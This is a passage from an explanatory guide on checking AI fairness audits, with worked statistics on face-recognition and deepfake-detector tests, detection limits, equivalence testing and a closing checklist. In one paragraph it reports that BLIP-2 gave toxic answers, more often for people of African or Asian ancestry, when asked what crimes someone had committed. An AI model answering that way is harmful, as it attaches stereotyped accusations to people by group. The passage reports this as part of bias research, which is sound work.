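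Existing public data could hardly have replaced the new set, because widely used collections contained few pictures of dark skin, and many recorded neither skin type nor a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis. The hospital's records contained suitable cases, which the researchers could find and label without recruiting new patients. But doctors usually take a biopsy only when they are unsure or suspect something serious, so the set contains harder cases than a phone app would receive from the general public. Part of the fall in AUC probably reflects this selection.

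## Checking a result before accepting it

People who act on a fairness test often receive only its conclusion, for instance that a model performs worse for one group or shows no significant bias. If they also have the group sizes and standard errors, they can check much of the conclusion themselves.

### Does another test set agree?

Xiang and colleagues tested person-detection models on two image datasets built for fairness testing, FHIBE and FACET, and got conflicting results. The models were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET.

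A person detector draws a box around each person, and its score depends on how closely the box matches the correct one. To find what else affected the score, the team trained decision trees to predict it from FHIBE's other labels. Scores varied with body pose (lying down, for example), contact such as hugging, the shape of the picture and the number of visible keypoints. Keypoints are 33 labelled places on the face and body. When few are visible, something is usually hiding part of the person. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, accuracy rose with the number of visible keypoints. Among pictures with many visible keypoints, the team found no statistically significant difference between skin tones.

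Suppose a detector finds 98% of people in full view and 80% of partly hidden people, whatever their skin tone. If 10% of the darker-skinned people in a test set are partly hidden and 20% of the lighter-skinned people are, the detector will find 96.2% of the darker-skinned people and 94.4% of the lighter-skinned people. In a test set with the hidden shares swapped, the two detection rates would swap too. Each measurement would be correct for its test set, but the gap would come from the difference in how many people are partly hidden, not from skin tone.

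This explanation of the conflict is plausible but unproven. Pictures with many visible keypoints are easier and fewer, so a real difference between skin tones would be harder to detect among them. The analysis also relied on FHIBE's labels, so it explains FHIBE's gap better than FACET's. The two sets differ in geography too. About 45% of FHIBE's pictures come from Africa and 4% from Europe, while the estimates for FACET are 3% and 50%. Skin tone therefore correlates with different places, cameras and surroundings in each set.

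Two programs tested on the same pictures can also favor different groups. Among the FHIBE groups that Xiang and colleagues compared, the face detector RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with the second-lightest skin type, while another detector, MTCNN, did best on women of African ancestry with the same skin type. (FHIBE records pronouns, so "men" and "women" here mean people who use "he" and "she".) Across all tasks, people who were under 30, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry were more often in the best-served groups, and people who were over 50, had darker skin or had African ancestry were more often in the worst-served ones.

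Some of these gaps had specific causes that a developer could fix:

- RetinaFace found men's faces less reliably, partly because bald heads were harder to detect.
- Programs that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair.
- Programs that check whether two pictures show the same person were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more between pictures.

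In the last case, training on more varied hairstyles might help more than adding pictures of women. But the team found these causes by searching many labels for ones that correlated with errors, so a developer should confirm them on new pictures before changing the training data.

The team also tested two models that connect pictures with text. CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of men and 38% of women. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry when asked what crimes someone had committed. The team had picked the prompts that BLIP-2 answered most often, although the model should decline to answer that question. This choice probably inflated the overall rate of toxic answers, but every group got the same prompts, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy.

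#### Are the pictures too easy?

Models tend to score better on FHIBE than on web pictures, perhaps partly because FHIBE's rules required the main person's full body to be in view in at least 70% of each vendor's pictures, and the head to be visible in all of them. The set therefore contains relatively few of the hidden bodies that seem to cause much of the disparity.

If a detector had a 10-point gap between groups for partly hidden people and none for others, a test set in which 20% of people were partly hidden would show a gap of 2 points. On a crowded street where 60% were partly hidden, the gap would be 6 points. Two test sets of posed, consented photographs could give similar results and both understate the gap on the street. Similar results are more convincing when the test sets come from different sources.

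### What could the test have missed?

The UK Home Office has chosen Idemia's software to replace Cognitec's, which produced more false matches for Black and Asian people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test with the same 401 recruited people. The lowest similarity score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. Any threshold between these scores gave no errors in 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 searches for people who were not in it. Cognitec's software missed 8% of people at the threshold where it produced no false matches.

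Others left out some of the result's conditions when they repeated it. The Home Office's *Summary* reported "no significant demographic variation in performance" at some settings. According to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026), a minister said the software "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance* reported that the software had no differences in performance between groups, without mentioning settings. A UK Parliament committee noticed the minister's qualification and questioned whether police had to keep to those settings.

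The published group sizes show how large a disparity the test could reliably have detected. Each person appeared in about ten searches, which are not independent. The simplest approach is to count people instead, and to call a person affected if any of those searches returns a false match. The table assumes that nobody in the second group is affected and uses an exact test at the 5% level:

| Groups compared | People tested | Minimum detectable gap in people affected |
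|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 203 and 198 | 3.9 points |
| Asian and white people | 98 and 168 | 4.3 points |
| Black and white people | 111 and 168 | 4.9 points |
| Black women and white men | 60 and 86 | 9.0 points |

For example, if no white people were affected, the difference would be significant only if at least four of the 111 Black people were. To have an 80% chance of seeing four or more, the true rate among Black people would have to be 4.9%.

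Finding no errors is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper limit on the share of people affected by a false match is 1.8% for white people, 2.7% for Black people and about 5% for Black women. The share of searches with a false match could be as little as a tenth of the share of people affected. But the test could have missed even a tenfold disparity. If 1% of Black people and 0.1% of white people were affected, it would have found no false matches in either group more than a quarter of the time.

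#### From 180,000 photos to 19 million

The police database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so false matches would be more common. In the test, raising the threshold from 1,860 to 2,343 reduced the share of searches with a false match from 10% to 1%. If the share kept falling tenfold for every 480 points or so, it would be about 0.004% at a threshold of 3,500. With a database 100 times as large, it would be about 0.4%, or one search in 250.

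This extrapolation is rough, but the same pattern predicts a highest wrong score of about 3,100 in the test, close to the actual 3,051. The error-free settings don't show how such false matches would be divided between groups. Black women had the highest false match rate, or tied for it, at each of the four lower thresholds for which the National Physical Laboratory published group results. The test pictures were mostly sharp, and poor ones could also change the scores.

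At a threshold of 2,010, the software returned a false match in 6.6% of searches for Black people and 3.5% for white people. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between the three ethnic groups (*p* = 0.088). Based on its standard errors, the 95% interval for the 3.1-point gap is about −0.2 to 6.4 points, and the minimum detectable gap is 4.7 points. The result is therefore consistent with equal false match rates for the two groups or a much higher rate for Black people.

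Under its criteria, the laboratory can call a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A smaller test is easier to pass under that rule because it detects fewer differences. The laboratory acknowledges that testing fewer people would have reduced its power to detect differences.

#### Testing for equality

An evaluator can use an equivalence test to support a claim that two groups fare about equally. The data must rule out a gap larger than a chosen margin, whichever group does worse. This extends the reversed test that Singh and colleagues suggested for companies. At the usual 5% level, the data rule out such a gap when its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. *Same Model, Different People* used this method with a margin of 5 points.

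Applying it to Idemia's software at the 2,010 threshold separates two results that both counted as "not significant":

| Comparison | Gap in false matches | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 points | −0.5 to 3.5 | Yes |
| Black and white people | 3.1 points | 0.4 to 5.8 | No |

A margin of 5 points is generous when the average rate is 5%. With a margin of 2 points, neither comparison would pass. The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, based on how much harm a gap would do.

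Narrow margins require large samples. If the true gap is zero and each person's result has variance σ², an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin *m* takes

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\times 2\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

people per group. For error rates of 5% and a margin of 2 points, this is about 2,030 people per group. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many.

#### A detection limit next to every result

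Roy and colleagues recommend reporting a minimum detectable gap for every attribute in an audit. In *KAISEN*, they calculated it from the number of positive cases in the attribute's smallest group, $n^+$, assuming a rate *p* of 30%:

$$\text{minimum detectable gap} = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n^+}}$$

In their synthetic patient data, the largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 positive cases, so the minimum detectable gap was 33 points. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether the model treated age groups equally or the audit was too small to detect a difference. The gap by race was 27 points and was significant for 11 diseases, while the gap by food security was 19 points and was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positive cases, compared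 with 123 in the smallest food security group.

The limits need checking too. Disability had a gap of 9.5 points, below its limit of 17, yet the gap was significant for every disease. This is probably because the researchers pooled three sets of patients for the significance tests but seem to have calculated the limits for only one set. Pooling would divide each limit by about 1.7, lowering the limit for disability to roughly 10 points.

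Their general table of sample sizes also contradicts itself. For 8,000 people per group, it lists 73% power to detect a 5-point gap, but a minimum detectable gap of 1.6 points. A test that usually detects a 1.6-point gap would almost never miss a 5-point one. The power figures fit a calculation in which only the positives, about one person in seven, count towards the rate, while the minimum detectable gaps appear to be based on everyone. A reader can catch such mistakes by recalculating one row.

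### Would the verdict survive a small change?

Many audits use a measured gap to decide whether a model passes, for example by requiring a gap of no more than 5 points. If the gap is close to that limit, a trivial change can reverse the decision.

Companies often run models with less precise numbers than the developers used, to save memory and time. In *Same Model, Different People*, the researchers kept the trained models, test records and decision thresholds fixed, and changed how computers carried out the calculations. They examined 60 pass-or-fail verdicts in detail. In 17, the confidence interval for the gap contained the 5-point limit, and less precise set-ups reversed six of them. In the other 43, the interval excluded the limit, and no verdict changed.

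The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results. They also found an exception at a different decision threshold, where an 8-bit number format turned a fail into a pass even though the original interval, 6.5 to 8.1 points, excluded the limit. But they set the rule in advance for a second, larger language model, and the pattern held. Two of the five verdicts whose interval contained the limit changed, and none of the other 15 did. Ordinary changes in precision are not a major threat to audits. When the researchers changed only the arithmetic and left the stored model as it was, no verdict changed under the tests they had planned.

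One of the reversals shows why a pass can mislead. The larger model failed because the shares of men and women it predicted to be employed differed by 5.7 points. Its 8-bit version passed with a gap of 4.2 points, but it predicted that 54% of people were employed, up from 45%. When the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that both versions selected the same number of people, the 8-bit version's gap was 5.4 points, and it failed too. The interval around the original 5.7-point gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the test had not established which side of the limit the gap was on.

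An evaluator can avoid this problem by allowing a third verdict, "undecided", whenever the interval contains the limit.

#### Resampling the test set

Resampling shows how much a result depends on which cases are in the test set. In *Fair Talking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 26,676 real and fake videos of people talking, balanced across 48 groups defined by race, gender and age. They trained programs to detect the fakes and measured the largest gap between groups in the share of real or fake videos classified correctly.

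The Xception detector's gap across eight groups by race and gender was 22 points after training on balanced data and 29 points after training on an equally large unbalanced set. The team concluded that balanced training reduces most disparities. But resampling the test videos gave 95% intervals of 10 to 36 points for the balanced version and 24 to 50 points for the unbalanced one. These intervals overlap considerably, and those for the other three detectors overlap too. Overlap does not rule out an improvement. Since both versions were tested on the same videos, a better check would be to recalculate the difference between their gaps in every resample.

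With all 48 groups, Xception's gap rose to 100 points, although it classified 99% of videos correctly overall. The test set had only 291 real videos, about six per group, so the detector probably misjudged every real video in one tiny group. The interval ran from 43 to 100 points. Best-to-worst gaps also tend to come out too large, and resampling does not correct this.

Wu and colleagues report another resampling check in which Xception's average gap after balanced training was 11.5 points, about half the original 22. Resampling normally makes such a gap larger on average. The two checks may have used different groups or procedures. A reader should not rely on either figure until the reason for the difference is clear.

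### Are the group labels right?

Wu and colleagues used software to label race, gender and age, and eight people then checked the labels. An expert inspected 30 of every 100 labels and accepted the batch if no more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. A test set balanced using these labels can therefore contain many people in the wrong group.

Ordinary statistical tests assume that demographic labels assigned by software are correct. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) developed tests of a face dataset's demographic makeup that account for the software's errors. Even their human annotators agreed so rarely on the two middle Fitzpatrick skin types that the team merged them.

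For a gap in error rates between two groups, an evaluator can hand-check a sample to find the share of correct labels in each group, $q_A$ and $q_B$. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (q_A+q_B-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

If 90% of the labels in each group are correct, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4. In the earlier example of a rare group, 99.4% of the people labelled "A" were labelled correctly, but only 32% of those labelled "B" belonged to group B. The measured gap is then 0.32 times the true gap, which is why a 5-point gap shrank to 1.6.

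Dividing the measured gap by the factor recovers the true gap, but it also increases the standard error by the same proportion. With a factor of 0.32, the evaluator needs about ten times as many people for the same precision. The correction fails if the labelling software and the model make errors on the same pictures, as they might with dark or blurred ones.

### Has the model already seen the test?

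A model can score better on test pictures that were in its training data than on new ones. Suppose a model misjudges 10% of new pictures from each of two groups, A and B. If half of group A's test pictures and a tenth of group B's were in its training data, and it gets all of those right, its measured error rates will be 5% for A and 9% for B, even though it is equally accurate on new pictures from both groups.

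Xiang and colleagues point out that many bias tests for models that handle pictures and text reuse pictures from the web, which is also the source of those models' training data. They removed any FHIBE pictures they found online, but FHIBE is now public, so later models may train on it. An evaluator can search a model's training data for copies, if the developer allows it, or compare the model's test score with its score on pictures taken after its training ended.

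The training and test sets need to contain different people, but that may not be enough. Wu and colleagues met this condition, but their real videos and their fakes also showed different people. On the standard test, Xception's AUC was 99.98%. On videos in which the real and fake versions showed the same people, it fell to 46%, no better than guessing. In a more controlled comparison with the same real videos and speech, all four detectors scored at least 98% when the fakes showed different people and between 42% and 55% when they showed the same people. The detectors had probably learned to tell one collection of faces from another. A fairness gap on the standard test may therefore be weak evidence of how well they detect fakes.

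#### Repeated use of one test

Developers can tune their models to a test they know, even without training on its pictures. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a model, all with a true gap of 5 points, and measures each gap with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the measurement errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 1 point on average. Versions tested on the same people have related errors, so the understatement is usually smaller, but the company should still test its chosen version on new people.

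The National Physical Laboratory used the same recruited people to test software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes another test with the same dataset. Reusing the dataset makes the products easier to compare. The laboratory ran Idemia's searches itself, so the company did not need to see the pictures. But buyers who choose the product that performs best on one dataset will tend to overestimate its performance.

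The thresholds at which Idemia's software made no errors were chosen using the same searches that were used to count its errors. A stricter test would choose the threshold using half of the people and count errors on the other half. The scores for right and wrong matches were 930 points apart, so the result would probably hold for similar pictures and a database of similar size.

### A short checklist

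- Look for a second test set from a different source. If the results conflict, compare cases of similar difficulty.
- Check whether the test cases are as hard as those the model will face.
- Find the number of people in each group, not just the number of pictures, and calculate the minimum detectable gap.
- Accept a claim of equality only if the whole confidence interval lies within a margin chosen in advance.
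- Treat a pass or fail as undecided if the interval contains the limit.
- Ask who assigned the group labels and how many were wrong in a hand-checked sample.
- Ask whether the model could have trained on the test cases, and how many versions the developer tried on them.
- Make sure that the version, settings and threshold in the test are the ones people will use.
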